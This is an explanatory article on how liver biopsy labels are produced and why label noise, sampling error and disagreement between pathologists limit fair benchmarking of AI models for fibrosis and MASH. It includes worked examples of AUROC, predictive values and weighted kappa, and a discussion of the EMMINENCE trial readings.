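# Evaluating medical AI against liver biopsy: label noise, disagreement between pathologists and fair benchmarking

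## How a liver biopsy becomes the label that a model is scored against

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue from long-term injury or inflammation. Its last stage, cirrhosis, can lead to liver failure or liver cancer. One common cause is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a fatty liver disease with inflammation and cell injury, which doctors called non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) until 2023. Many people have a fatty liver, but only some develop serious scarring. Liver specialists need to identify those patients, and drug developers need to tell whether a treatment has helped them.

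Doctors have traditionally assessed liver disease by biopsy. A doctor takes a thin core of liver tissue with a needle, and a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, examines it under a microscope. *Medical liver biopsy* (Boyd, Cain and colleagues, 2019) cites a British audit that found clinically significant bleeding in 0.4% of cases and death in 0.11%. Biopsy is therefore unsuitable for screening a population, so researchers have built AI models that estimate the stage of disease from blood tests or scans. They have also built models that grade digital images of the biopsy slide, in the hope of faster and more consistent readings.

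Developers test a liver model by comparing its output with an answer that they treat as correct. In diagnostic research, the model is called the index test and the method that supplies the answer is called the reference standard. In liver disease, the reference standard is usually a pathologist's reading of a biopsy, and the stage or grade the pathologist assigns is the label. The label can differ from the true state of the liver because the needle missed the worst of the disease, the pathologist misjudged the slide or, sometimes, a clerk entered the wrong code. Researchers call this difference label noise. A liver model's accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with the labels, and what the figure means depends on how people made them.

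### From the needle to the slide

The operator usually finds the liver by ultrasound, numbs the skin and passes a cutting needle between two ribs. For patients whose blood clots poorly, the operator may instead reach the liver through the jugular vein, which tends to yield smaller cores. According to Choi (2025), in *Histological and Molecular Evaluation of Liver Biopsies*, a core taken through the skin is typically 10–30 mm long and 1.2–2 mm wide, or about one 50,000th of the liver, and disease does not spread evenly through the organ.

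Boyd and colleagues prefer a biopsy core 20–25 mm long with 10–12 portal tracts, the small bundles of blood vessels and bile duct that pathologists use to orient themselves in the tissue. Biopsies have often been smaller than this. *A systematic review of the quality of liver biopsy specimens* (2006) found 32 published series of biopsies taken through the skin that reported these measures, and the average core was 17.7 mm long with 7.5 complete portal tracts.

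Laboratory technicians fix the core in formalin to stop it decaying, remove the water, embed the tissue in paraffin, slice it very thinly and mount the slices on glass. The first stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei blue but turns both cytoplasm and scar pink, so the laboratory adds a second stain for collagen, the main protein of scar tissue. The second stain is usually trichrome, though some centres use Sirius red, which Choi describes as more sensitive.

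The choice of stain can change whether a pathologist recognises cirrhosis. For *Liver biopsy quality criteria to exclude cirrhosis* (2025), researchers generated 36,000 virtual biopsies of different sizes from slides of whole livers from 12 patients with cirrhosis and 12 with a vascular disorder. An expert pathologist judged whether each virtual biopsy showed cirrhosis. In those that imitated biopsies taken through the skin, the pathologist recognised cirrhosis in 86% of the cirrhotic samples stained with Picrosirius red and 83% of those stained with trichrome, a small difference due to the stain alone.

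The quality of slide preparation also varies. Participants in the Forum for Collaborative Research's *Best Practices for Increasing Reliability* (2020), a webinar about liver drug trials, complained of shredded sections, overstained trichrome and knife marks. They also reported that a trial's central pathologist often read a biopsy very differently from the local pathologist after the laboratory had cut additional sections, so the two may have looked at different sections of the same biopsy.

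A scanner can then turn the glass slide into a digital image. A model that grades slides uses the same sliver of tissue as the pathologist, so an unrepresentative core biases both in the same direction. A blood test or an imaging scan reflects far more of the body than the core. If the needle missed scarring that the imaging scan detected, the scan's correct result is counted as an error.

### What the pathologist writes down

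Pathologists look for three features of MASH: steatosis (fat in more than 5% of liver cells), lobular inflammation (immune cells scattered among the liver cells) and ballooning (swelling of injured liver cells). Brunt (2016), in *Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, explains that the pathologists of the NASH Clinical Research Network (NASH CRN), a research consortium set up by the US National Institutes of Health, require ballooning for a diagnosis of steatohepatitis, so fat with inflammation is not enough. The diagnosis therefore depends on ballooning, one of the features that pathologists agree on least.

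In adults with MASH, scarring usually begins around the small central veins, where it spreads along the blood channels and around single cells in a chicken-wire pattern. Later it appears around the portal tracts, then forms bands, or septa, that bridge one vessel to another. In cirrhosis, thick bands enclose nodules of liver cells. Pathologists assess scarring separately from activity, which may subside. The stage describes scarring, and the grade describes activity. A patient can have MASH with no fibrosis, and a patient with cirrhosis may no longer have the fat and ballooning that led to it.

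The most used scoring system in MASH research comes from Kleiner and colleagues (2005), in *Design and validation of a histological scoring system*. As Brunt recounts, nine liver pathologists read 32 adult biopsies twice and 18 children's biopsies once, recorded 14 features, and used regression to find which were associated with a separately made diagnosis of NASH. The NAFLD activity score (NAS), which runs from 0 to 8, is the sum of the scores for the three features that remained: steatosis (0–3), lobular inflammation (0–3) and ballooning (0–2).

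The NAS does not replace the diagnosis. A biopsy with steatosis 3, inflammation 1 and ballooning 0 has a NAS of 4, and so does one with steatosis 1, inflammation 1 and ballooning 2, but only the second meets the network's requirement for steatohepatitis. Brunt reports that in a later set of 976 adult biopsies, 75% of the definite steatohepatitis cases had a NAS of 5 or more, but so did 7% of the biopsies that pathologists had diagnosed as not NASH. A model trained to predict a NAS of 5 or more therefore has a different target from one trained to predict MASH.

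Researchers use several five-step scales for fibrosis. METAVIR and Scheuer are common in viral hepatitis. The table's METAVIR wording comes from *Comparison of different noninvasive scores for assessing hepatic fibrosis* (2024), a paper on hepatitis C, and its Scheuer wording comes from *A simple noninvasive model to predict significant fibrosis in children* (2021), a paper on hepatitis B.

| Stage | NASH CRN | METAVIR | Scheuer |
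|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fibrosis | No fibrosis | No fibrosis |
| 1 | Scar around the central veins, delicate (1a) or dense (1b), or around portal tracts only (1c) | Portal fibrosis without septa | Enlarged, fibrotic portal tracts |
| 2 | Scar around both central veins and portal tracts | Portal fibrosis with few septa | Septa around or between portal tracts, architecture intact |
| 3 | Bridging fibrosis | Numerous septa, no cirrhosis | Distorted architecture, no obvious cirrhosis |
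| 4 | Cirrhosis | Cirrhosis | Probable or definite cirrhosis |

Fibrosis scales can use the same stage numbers but define them differently. A biopsy with a few septa joining portal tracts is stage 2 on the METAVIR and Scheuer scales but may be stage 3 on the NASH CRN scale, because these septa count as bridges. Anyone who trains a model on hepatitis C patients and tests it on MASH patients has to check for this difference before attributing a one-stage error to the model.

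### Stages are not amounts of scar

Arithmetic on fibrosis stage numbers can mislead because the amount of scar does not rise evenly from one stage to the next. In *Collagen Proportionate Area and Histological Grading of Fibrosis*, Bartholdy, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) retrieved old biopsies from 166 Danish patients with fatty liver disease, asked a pathologist to stage them, and used software to measure what share of the tissue area was collagen. The median was 4.1% at F0, 6.5% at F1, 6.4% at F2, 10.4% at F3 and 19.4% at F4. It did not rise between F1 and F2, which differ in where the scar sits, but it nearly doubled between F3 and F4.

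*Biased Quantification of Rat Liver Fibrosis* (2023), which also discusses human scoring, cites work in which the measured amount of scar could be the same at METAVIR F0 and F4. It argues that the labels could just as well be the words "mild", "moderate" and "severe", which nobody would try to average.

*Deep learning-based quantification of NAFLD/NASH progression in human liver biopsies* (Heinemann et al., 2022) describes a system that scores biopsies in the pathologist's numerical range but on a continuous scale. A fibrosis score of 2.5 from such a system places a biopsy between stages 2 and 3. It does not mean that the biopsy has half a stage more scar than one scored 2, because a stage is not a unit of scar. Likewise, an "average error of 0.5 stages" adds up steps of unequal size.

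### Five sources of ground truth

Machine-learning researchers call the reference answer "ground truth". In liver studies it can come from at least five places.

The easiest label to obtain is the one in the routine report. For the hepatitis C comparison above, researchers extracted the stages from a database. Such labels are plentiful and resemble ordinary practice, but they may come from many pathologists with slightly different thresholds. Label errors can then differ systematically between hospitals. If one hospital's pathologist tends to assign higher stages and its scans come from one brand of machine, a model can learn to treat that brand as a sign of fibrosis. The Japanese study *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease* (2019) had a general pathologist at the local hospital and two central experts, who agreed on a joint diagnosis, read the same slides,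 which allows routine labels to be compared with specialist ones.

Using a single central reader removes disagreement between readers but keeps that reader's own bias. A reader who assigns stage F2 a little early will do so throughout the dataset, which replaces random error with systematic error. Having the same person reread every slide will not reveal this bias. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunities in Liver Pathology* (Allaume, Rabilloud and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 42 deep-learning studies of liver slides and listed ground truth from one expert as one sign of high risk of bias. *An integrated gene-to-outcome multimodal database for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2023) describes a compromise in which three pathologists harmonised their scoring, tested their agreement on 20 cases, and then divided 940 cases among themselves, so each of those 940 labels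 still came from one pathologist.

When several pathologists read a slide independently, researchers can use the majority or the median reading as the label. The median suits ordered stages: readings of F1, F2 and F4 have no majority, but their median is F2. Combining readings helps because independent errors tend to cancel. If three readers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Errors caused by a faint stain or a poor core are not independent, because all three readers see the same flaw, and adding more readers does not help. The median also discards how much the readers disagreed. The separate readings are worth keeping, since a slide that split the readers gives less information about a model than one on which they all agreed.

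The rule for combining pathologists' readings can itself bias the labels. In *Real-time shear wave elastography (SWE) assessment of short- and long-term treatment outcome* (2018), two pathologists staged each biopsy, and the researchers used the higher stage when the two differed. Suppose each reader independently stages one slide in ten too high and one in ten too low. Taking the higher reading then makes 19% of the labels too high and 1% too low.

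Other studies settle disagreements by adjudication. In *Retrospective analysis of predictors for significant hepatic inflammation* (2026), two pathologists graded inflammation on the Scheuer scale, and a third, senior pathologist decided where they differed. Participants in the Forum for Collaborative Research's webinar objected that if the third person is the better expert, that person should read all the slides. Adjudication also can't correct a slide to which the first two readers gave the same wrong grade, because the third never examines it.

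The NASH CRN's pathologists read biopsies together at one microscope with several eyepieces. *Clinical associations of portal-based disease in MASLD* (2025) reports that at least three of the nine must attend, that five or six usually do, and that they discuss their differences and vote. Discussion can preserve a finding that a median score would hide, such as a ballooned cell that only one person noticed. But the webinar's participants warned that consensus sessions can end in everyone following a leader, or in bargaining over biopsy after biopsy. A label from six pathologists may then carry little more information than a label from the most confident of them, and nobody can check this unless each pathologist records a score before the discussion.

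Finally, some researchers use a substitute for the biopsy reading. One is elastography, which measures how fast a vibration travels through the liver, a speed that depends on stiffness, and allows much larger study samples. But inflammation and congestion also stiffen the liver, and the cut-offs that convert stiffness into a fibrosis stage came from comparisons with biopsy, so these labels carry over the biopsy's errors and add others. The webinar's participants made a similar point about blood markers, saying that a marker modelled on biopsy cannot be more accurate than biopsy.

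Diagnosis codes are an even weaker substitute. Bartholdy and colleagues used Danish registry entries to identify 784 people whose biopsies were recorded as showing both fat and fibrosis. They obtained tissue for 238 and excluded 72, for reasons including too little material, healthy liver and a different disease. The pathologist found no fibrosis in 44 of the remaining 166. Some of that disagreement may come from using fresh sections and a single reader rather than from coding errors. A model trained on the codes would still have been trained on those 44 people as examples of fibrosis.

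### Cutting the stages in two

Most accuracy figures require a yes-or-no label, so researchers split the scale, commonly at F2 or higher or at F3 or higher. *Non-Invasive Tests as a Replacement for Liver Biopsy* (2025) defines the first as "significant fibrosis" and the second as "advanced fibrosis". The following example uses ten invented patients to show how the measures work. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as positive for advanced fibrosis.

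| Patient | Biopsy stage | Advanced on biopsy? | Model score | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F4 | Yes | 92 | Positive |
| B | F3 | Yes | 81 | Positive |
| C | F2 | No | 74 | Positive |
| D | F3 | Yes | 66 | Positive |
| E | F1 | No | 58 | Positive |
| F | F3 | Yes | 45 | Negative |
| G | F2 | No | 40 | Negative |
| H | F1 | No | 31 | Negative |
| I | F0 | No | 22 | Negative |
| J | F0 | No | 12 | Negative |

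Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-diseased patients who test negative, here four of six, or 67%. The predictive values start from the test result, which is all a doctor has in the clinic. Three of the five patients who test positive have advanced fibrosis on biopsy, so the positive predictive value is 60%. Four of the five who test negative do not have it, so the negative predictive value is 80%.

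Predictive values depend on the proportion of people in the sample who have the disease. If 40 out of 1,000 people have advanced fibrosis, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity finds 30 of the 40 and gives 320 false positives. Its positive predictive value drops to about 9%.

All four measures depend on the threshold of 50, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen non-diseased one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a diseased and a non-diseased patient. The test ranks patients A and B above all six non-diseased patients, D above five and F above four. It therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

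The split discards most of what the pathologist recorded. Missing patient A, who has cirrhosis, would count the same as missing patient F. A false alarm for patient C, who is one stage below the cutoff, would count the same as one for patient J, who has no scarring. Moving the cutoff also changes the result. If disease is defined as F2 or higher, the same ten scores give an AUROC of 22/24, or 0.92.

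Case mix, the distribution of stages in the sample, matters even more. If the researchers leave out the difficult patients, those at F1 and F2, the model ranks every remaining pair correctly and its AUROC is 1.00, even though none of its scores have changed. Two AUROCs from different samples are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many patients in each sample had a stage next to the cut.

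### Weighted kappa

For agreement on the full scale, researchers prefer kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Suppose that two pathologists grade ballooning in 100 biopsies:

| | Second reader: 0 | Second reader: 1 | Second reader: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: 0 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
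| First reader: 1 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| First reader: 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

They disagree by one grade in 32 biopsies and by two grades in 4. To find what chance would give, multiply each row total by each column total and divide by 100. Readers who assigned grades at random, but in these proportions, would disagree by one grade in 42 biopsies and by two grades in 24. Kappa is then

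κ = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance).

Linear weights give a one-grade disagreement 1 penalty point and a two-grade disagreement 2 points. The observed penalty is 32 + 8 = 40, the expected penalty is 42 + 48 = 90, and kappa is 1 − 40/90, or 0.56. Quadratic weights square the distance, so a two-grade disagreement gets 4 points. The observed and expected penalties become 48 and 138, and kappa rises to 0.65. Without weights, every disagreement counts the same, and kappa is 1 − 36/66, or 0.45.

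The readings are identical in all three cases, but a reader who saw only the three numbers might think they came from three pairs of pathologists of quite different skill. Papers should therefore report kappa together with its weights and the set of biopsies used. Heinemann and colleagues give a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66 between their system and the pathologist for steatosis on the test biopsies. Allaume and colleagues, who describe the same system in their review, give 0.92 for steatosis and do not name the weights. It would be unwise to compare either number with another team's before finding out why these two differ.

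### Noise in training, noise in testing

Developers use labels twice, once to fit the model and once to score it, and errors do different damage at each step.

If errors in the training labels fall at random in both directions, a model fitted to enough biopsies can average much of them out and may come closer to the true stage than a typical single label does. A flexible model trained on few examples can also memorise the errors. Errors that lean one way do not average out, so a model trained on the labels of a pathologist who tends to assign too high a stage will do the same.

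Noise in the test labels distorts a model's score without changing the model. Patient C's biopsy, for example, was read as F2, and the model gave this patient a score of 74. If a second pathologist reads the slide as F3, that one changed label raises the AUROC for advanced fibrosis from 0.875 to 0.96 (24/25). A larger test set makes the score more stable but does not remove this kind of error. The score can also be too high when the same pathologist labels both the training and the test biopsies, because a model that has learned that pathologist's biases scores better than one that stages the fibrosis correctly.

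Much depends on where the test patients come from. Internal validation means testing within the population that supplied the training data. Developers may set some patients aside or use the bootstrap. Bartholdy and colleagues used the bootstrap for their predictions of death and liver disease, drawing 500 random resamples of their own patients to estimate how much the model's fit to those patients had inflated its performance. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places or periods not used in its development, or on patients examined with different equipment. The terms can be confusing because machine-learning researchers also use "validation set" for the data with which they tune a model before any test.

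Some study designs fall between internal and external validation. In *High-Throughput, Machine Learning–Based Quantification of Steatosis, Inflammation, Ballooning, and Fibrosis*, Forlano and colleagues (2020) derived their algorithm from the first 100 of 246 consecutive patients in London and validated it on the other 146. The second group was new to the algorithm but came from the same series of patients, and Allaume and colleagues list the study as having no external validation. In their review, which covers work up to the end of 2022, 13 of 22 studies of liver tumours used an external set, but none of the 20 studies of fibrosis, fatty liver and other non-tumour disease did. One reason they give is that tumour researchers can use a large public archive of slides, while no equivalent existed for liver inflammation and metabolic disease.

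When a model is tested at a new hospital, the pathologists staging the biopsies also change. If the model's agreement with the biopsy falls there, the cause may be unfamiliar patients, a different scanner, or local pathologists who draw the line between F2 and F3 differently. Separating these explanations requires a set of slides staged by pathologists from both hospitals.

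## Two samples from the same liver: how much the needle misses

Rereading a slide shows how much pathologists disagree, but researchers need a second sample from the same liver to find out what the needle missed. Doctors rarely take one because each extra needle pass adds to the risk of bleeding. The direct evidence therefore comes from a handful of studies in which doctors took two cores from each patient, and from surgically removed livers, which researchers can sample repeatedly.

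### Two cores from one patient

Regev, Berho and colleagues studied 124 patients with chronic hepatitis C in *Sampling error and intraobserver variation in liver biopsy* (2002). They had presented the results at a conference in 1999, and Levin reproduces the abstract in *Potential for Liver Biopsy Sampling Error*. Doctors took one core from the right lobe and one from the left lobe of each patient's liver, guiding the needle with a laparoscope, a camera inserted through the abdominal wall. Two liver pathologists then read the coded slides in random order.

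The lobes differed by at least one fibrosis stage in 41 patients (33.1%), but by two stages in only three patients. In 18 patients (14.5%), one lobe showed cirrhosis and the other stage 3. According to the abstract, sampling error may hide cirrhosis in 14.5% of patients. That figure is too high for a single biopsy, because a doctor who samples one lobe at random would pick the milder one half the time. A better estimate is about 7%, plus any patients whose cirrhosis both cores missed.

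Some of the disagreement came from the pathologists. When they reread 50 samples, one changed the stage in 7% of them and the other in 10%. They would have staged two identical cores differently about that often, so inconsistent reading might explain a quarter of the 33.1%.

For *Sampling variability of liver biopsy in nonalcoholic fatty liver disease*, Ratziu, Charlotte and colleagues (2005) took two cores from each of 51 patients with fatty liver disease, and 41% of the pairs differed by a stage or more. Both cores came from the same lobe, as Chowdhury and Mehta (2022) point out in *Liver biopsy for assessment of chronic liver diseases*, so sampling both lobes would not have solved the problem. Of 17 patients with bridging fibrosis in one core, six (35%) had mild fibrosis or none in the other. Those six patients, 12% of the total, each had a gap of at least two stages, compared with only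 2.4% of patients in the study by Regev and colleagues. The difference may come from the disease or from the size of the cores.

The paired cores also differed in the features of activity. Agreement was substantial only for steatosis, moderate for ballooning and barely present for lobular inflammation. In 18% of patients, one core showed ballooning and the other did not. When a single core showed no steatohepatitis, that result was right at best 74% of the time. One pathologist's repeat readings of the same slide varied less than the two cores did, so inconsistent reading cannot explain most of the difference between cores.

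### Why scarring is uneven and small cores look milder

*Liver Biopsy for Histological Assessment: The Case in Favor* calls the sampling risk "partly theoretical" because inflammation and scarring are usually spread widely and evenly in most liver diseases. But a disease that affects the whole liver can still leave scarred and healthy tissue a millimetre apart, because scarring starts around particular vessels. *Liver Biopsy in Metabolic-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* (2026) gives the width of a lobule, the liver's repeating unit, as 0.5–1 mm, so many cores are only one or two lobules wide.

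Stiffness and the way scars regress also differ between regions of the liver. *The Relationship Between Non-Invasive Tests and Digital Pathology for Quantifying Liver Fibrosis* (2025) cites work linking these differences to uneven activity of the stellate cells, which produce collagen. Magnetic resonance elastography, a type of MRI, can map stiffness across the liver in living patients. In *Spatial heterogeneity in liver stiffness does not predict clinical outcomes* (2025), 41% of the patients with fatty liver disease had uneven stiffness, and the unevenness grew as average stiffness rose.

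Small cores tend to make the disease look milder because a pathologist has to see a bridge to assign stage 3 and nodules to assign cirrhosis. A short core may contain neither, and a narrow one may cut a bridge off before it reaches the next vessel. Suppose that each 5 mm of core from a liver with bridging fibrosis has a 40% chance of containing a recognisable bridge, independently of the rest. A 5 mm core then shows the bridging 40% of the time, a 15 mm core 78% (1 − 0.6³) and a 25 mm core 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Extra length helps less than this in real cores, because neighbouring stretches of tissue resemble each other.

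The pathologist Peter Scheuer's editorial on Bedossa, Dargère and Paradis (2003), *Sampling variability of liver fibrosis in chronic hepatitis C*, describes an Italian experiment on the effect of biopsy size. Colloredo and colleagues scored 161 biopsies at least 30 mm long from people with hepatitis B or C, then masked part of each section and scored the visible tissue again. The scores for both scarring and inflammation fell, and they also fell when the researchers narrowed the visible strip from 1.4 mm to 1 mm. The patients and cores were the same each time, so only the amount of visible tissue can explain the change.

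Breakage can also make cirrhosis harder to recognise. In the study of virtual biopsies from cirrhotic livers, *Liver biopsy quality criteria to exclude cirrhosis*, the pathologist recognised cirrhosis in 89% of intact 15 mm samples, 88% of those made up of one 10 mm piece and one 5 mm piece, and 84% of those made up of three 5 mm pieces.

Badly scarred livers are the most likely to yield broken cores. *Digital Pathology Quantification of the Continuum of Cirrhosis Severity* (Petitjean, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed five cores from each of 20 livers with cirrhosis due to hepatitis C, and about two-thirds of the cores failed the usual adequacy criteria because the tissue was brittle. In the one liver examined in detail, the software gave the highest severity scores to the short and fragmented cores. Breakage that leads a pathologist to understage a biopsy can apparently raise a program's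 score.

### How much a longer core helps

The usual reply to the problem of sampling error is that doctors should take better biopsies. Brunt writes that the shortcomings of biopsy "can largely be overcome once understood". Studies of virtual biopsies give some idea of how much a longer sample alone can reduce the error.

Bedossa and colleagues stained large sections from 17 surgically removed livers with hepatitis C, scanned them, and cut the images into strips as wide as a needle core and from 2.5 to 200 mm long. They compared the METAVIR stage of each strip with that of the whole section. The stage was correct in 65% of 15 mm strips and 75% of 25 mm strips, with no substantial improvement beyond that length. Errors were more common in the middle stages than in F0 and F4, partly because a reading at either end of the scale can be wrong in only one direction. They staged the strips by the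 amount of scar alone, ignoring nodules, which may have exaggerated the errors in cirrhosis.

Results also varied between samples when software measured the scar area precisely. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 55% in 15 mm samples and 45% in 25 mm samples. Bedossa and colleagues remark that this much variation would rule out any laboratory test for clinical use.

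In *Effect of liver biopsy size on MASLD fibrosis assessment*, Field, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in fatty liver disease, using software instead of a human reader. They took one section from each of 100 liver specimens, 20 at each stage from F0 to F4. Their microscope detects collagen in unstained tissue by its response to a laser, and the software converts the pattern into a stage. The software's agreement with the pathologist's stage for the whole section (linear weighted kappa) was 0.61 for 5 mm virtual cores, 0.65 for 15 mm and 0.72 for 30 mm, with little gain beyond 20 mm. Kappa was still only 0.78 when the software analysed the whole section, so core size accounted for less than half of the shortfall from perfect agreement at 15 mm.

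The same paper measures sampling error more cleanly. Field and colleagues compared pairs of 15 mm virtual cores taken side by side from the same section. The software's stages for the paired cores agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The same program read both cores from one image, so the disagreement must have come from the tissue itself. Four of the ten authors work for HistoIndex, which makes the imaging system, though this result does little to favor the company.

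Field and colleagues conclude that the position of the core does not affect accuracy, but they tested this only within single sections and acknowledge that they did not compare the left and right lobes or deep and shallow tissue. Bedossa and colleagues also took their reference from one section per liver. Both designs probably understate the error for a whole organ. Petitjean and colleagues sampled more widely, taking one core from each of five different segments in 20 livers. A pathologist divided cirrhosis into three substages, from 4A (mostly thin bands of scar) to 4C (widespread thick bands and small nodules). All five cores had the same substage in only five of the 20 livers, although the poor quality of many cores must have contributed to the disagreement.

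For recognising cirrhosis, extra length stopped helping even sooner. In *Liver biopsy quality criteria to exclude cirrhosis*, sensitivity levelled off at 15 mm, where it was 88%. It exceeded 90% in livers at substages 4B and 4C, but was 59% in those at 4A. A second pathologist, who read 4,800 of the virtual biopsies, had nearly the same overall sensitivity. The study included four livers at each substage, so 59% is a rough figure. Still, the missed cases were mostly those closest to F3, which are also the hardest to detect with a blood test or a scan.

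Field and colleagues report that the British, European and American guidelines all recommend a biopsy length of 20–25 mm, which Boyd and colleagues also prefer, and that Britain's Royal College of Pathologists classes a total length above 20 mm as good, 10–20 mm as compromised and less than 10 mm as inadequate. The European Society for Pediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition (2026) also recommends more than 20 mm for children, though it notes that nobody has studied sampling error in them.

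*EUS–guided liver biopsy* (2025) compared three ways of taking the tissue, using a looser standard of more than 15 mm in length and more than six complete portal tracts. Only 18 of 50 biopsies through the skin, 11 of 37 through the jugular vein and 10 of 52 through an endoscope met it. The main trial of resmetirom, a drug for MASH, required longer cores of at least 20 mm, but Field and colleagues point out that its report does not describe how anyone checked the length.

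A minimum length is worth enforcing because it removes the worst labels, but much of the error remains. By Bedossa and colleagues' figures, going from 15 mm to 25 mm lowers the share of wrong stages from 35% to 25%. Chindamo, Nunes-Pannain and colleagues go further in the subtitle of *Intermediate fibrosis staging in hepatitis C*, calling this "a problem not overcome by optimal samples or pathologists' expertise". Cirrhotic tissue also breaks more easily, so excluding short or broken cores may remove patients with cirrhosis more often than others and change the case mix on which a model is tested.

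### Slide-reading AI and whole-liver tests

Extra pathologists cannot correct an unrepresentative core, and a simple formula shows how much error they leave. Take a continuous measurement such as the amount of scar, and assume that sampling errors and reading errors are independent. If *n* pathologists read the same slide, the variance of their average is

sampling variance + (reading variance ÷ *n*).

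If the sampling variance is 3 and the reading variance is 2, in arbitrary units, the total variance for a single core is 5 with one reader and 3.7 with three. It would still be 3 with an unlimited number of readers. One reader scoring two independent cores reduces it to 2.5, which is lower than any number of readers could achieve with one core.

Scheuer suggests that sampling variation matters less in large studies, where it is likely to be random and to go in both directions. That helps researchers estimate a group's average stage, but it helps less when they measure a model's accuracy, because small cores tend to give milder stages and each patient's result is compared with that patient's own label.

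The effect of this error on a model's score depends on whether the model reads the biopsy slide or a scan of the whole liver. Suppose 100 patients all have bridging fibrosis and the needle misses it in 20 of them. A flawless slide-reading model finds bridging in only 80 slides. It agrees with a flawless pathologist on every slide, but both assign the wrong stage to 20 patients. A flawless scan of the whole liver identifies all 100 patients, but the evaluation counts 20 of those correct answers as false positives. Even a perfect scan could not reach an AUROC of 1 against such labels.

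A slide-reading model's score and a scan's score are not comparable, even when both come from the same patients and biopsies. The model's score shows how well software can replace the pathologist at the microscope, while the scan's score also includes sampling error from the needle. *The Relationship Between Non-Invasive Tests and Digital Pathology for Quantifying Liver Fibrosis* treats the bias of small cores as a basic limit on any validation against biopsy, one that digital pathology cannot remove.

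Sampling error does not explain every disagreement between biopsy and a scan or blood test. Said, Bouzaidi and Debbeche compared biopsy with FibroTest, which combines several blood markers, in patients with hepatitis C, and the two disagreed about fibrosis in 13 of 65 cases. The researchers attributed four of the disagreements to the biopsy and six to the blood test, and could not explain the other three. The odds of a disagreement were nearly three times as high when the biopsy was shorter than 15 mm. Developers could report results separately for short and long biopsies. If a test agrees much better with the long ones, sampling error has probably lowered its overall score.

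The equivalent check for a slide-reading model is to run it on several cores from the same liver. Petitjean and colleagues did this with FibroNest, a program that combines many measurements of collagen fibres into one severity score. The score's coefficient of variation across the five cores from a liver averaged 16.7%, compared with 41.4% for collagen area alone. Petitjean and colleagues, three of whom work for the program's maker, PharmaNest, conclude that the score is more robust to sampling.

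But a steady score is useful only if it also separates patients. The patients' average scores had a mean of 6.62 and a standard deviation of 0.85. A 16.7% variation around that mean is about 1.1, so cores from one liver differed from each other more than the patients' averages did. All 20 patients were ill enough to need a transplant, so the score would probably separate a more varied group better.

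When a trial compares a biopsy before treatment with one afterwards, both are subject to sampling error. Ratziu, Bugianesi and colleagues (2007) compared the changes reported in studies of fatty liver disease with the variation expected from sampling alone. No study showed a change in ballooning or activity grade larger than that variation. Even software that reads both slides perfectly would report a difference between two parts of the liver as a change in the patient.

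## Three pathologists read the same 678 biopsies: disagreement in the EMMINENCE trial

EMMINENCE was a phase 2 trial of MSDC-0602K, a drug designed to increase insulin sensitivity, in patients with MASH. Patients had one biopsy before treatment and another after 12 months, and a single expert pathologist scored them by the NASH CRN system. The pathologist read the first biopsies twice, once to decide who could enter the trial and again at the end, when they were mixed in random order with the 12-month biopsies. On the second reading, nearly a quarter of the patients no longer qualified for the trial, and about one in eight no longer had a diagnosis of MASH. Sampling error cannot explain the change, because both readings used the same tissue.

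The drug improved insulin sensitivity and blood markers of liver injury but did not improve the biopsy results, which was its main target. In *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials*, Davison, Harrison and colleagues (2020) then had two more expert liver pathologists read the 678 biopsies from the 339 patients who had a complete pair. The three readers worked independently from digital images and did not know who had received the drug.

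The three pathologists' agreement (linear weighted kappa) was 0.61 for steatosis, 0.52 for ballooning, 0.48 for fibrosis and 0.33 for lobular inflammation. Davison and colleagues had not expected agreement to be higher for steatosis than for fibrosis, which specialists generally believe is read more reliably. Agreement was also poor on the two outcomes that US and European regulators accept as grounds for early drug approval. Unweighted kappa was 0.40 for resolution of MASH without worse fibrosis and 0.37 for improvement in fibrosis without worse MASH. Both outcomes combine several scores from two biopsies, so one misread score can change the result.

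Stephen Harrison, a co-author, gives simpler figures in his slide presentation *Challenges with Histological System*. All three pathologists gave the same grade in about 45% of cases for inflammation and for ballooning. They agreed on whether the patient had MASH in 69% of cases, but on the full NAS in only 12%.

Only 53.7% of the patients enrolled in the trial would have qualified on all three pathologists' readings. One pathologist's rejection was enough to exclude a patient from this group, so the figure does not mean that nearly half the patients were wrongly enrolled. If each pathologist had independently rejected 19% of the patients, all three would have agreed to accept about 53% (0.81³ ≈ 0.53).

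### One reader, two readings

Davison and colleagues also measured how well one of the added readers, Pathologist B, agreed with their own earlier scores. On 400 biopsies, kappa was 0.86 for steatosis, 0.85 for fibrosis, 0.84 for ballooning and 0.66 for inflammation. Between different pathologists, kappa for fibrosis was only 0.48. Measured as the shortfall from 1, Pathologist B's inconsistency (0.15) would explain less than a third of the disagreement between pathologists (0.52), which suggests that most of it came from lasting differences in where they set the boundaries between stages. However, Pathologist B reread each patient's two biopsies as a pair, which may have made the scores look more consistent than they were. Nobody tested the third pathologist in this way.

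Pathologist A, the original reader, gave systematically lower scores on the second reading. As a result, when Davison and colleagues compared A's two readings of each patient's first biopsy, taken before any treatment, 16% of patients appeared to meet the trial's main target. A drug in this field is expected to add only 10–20 percentage points to the response rate.

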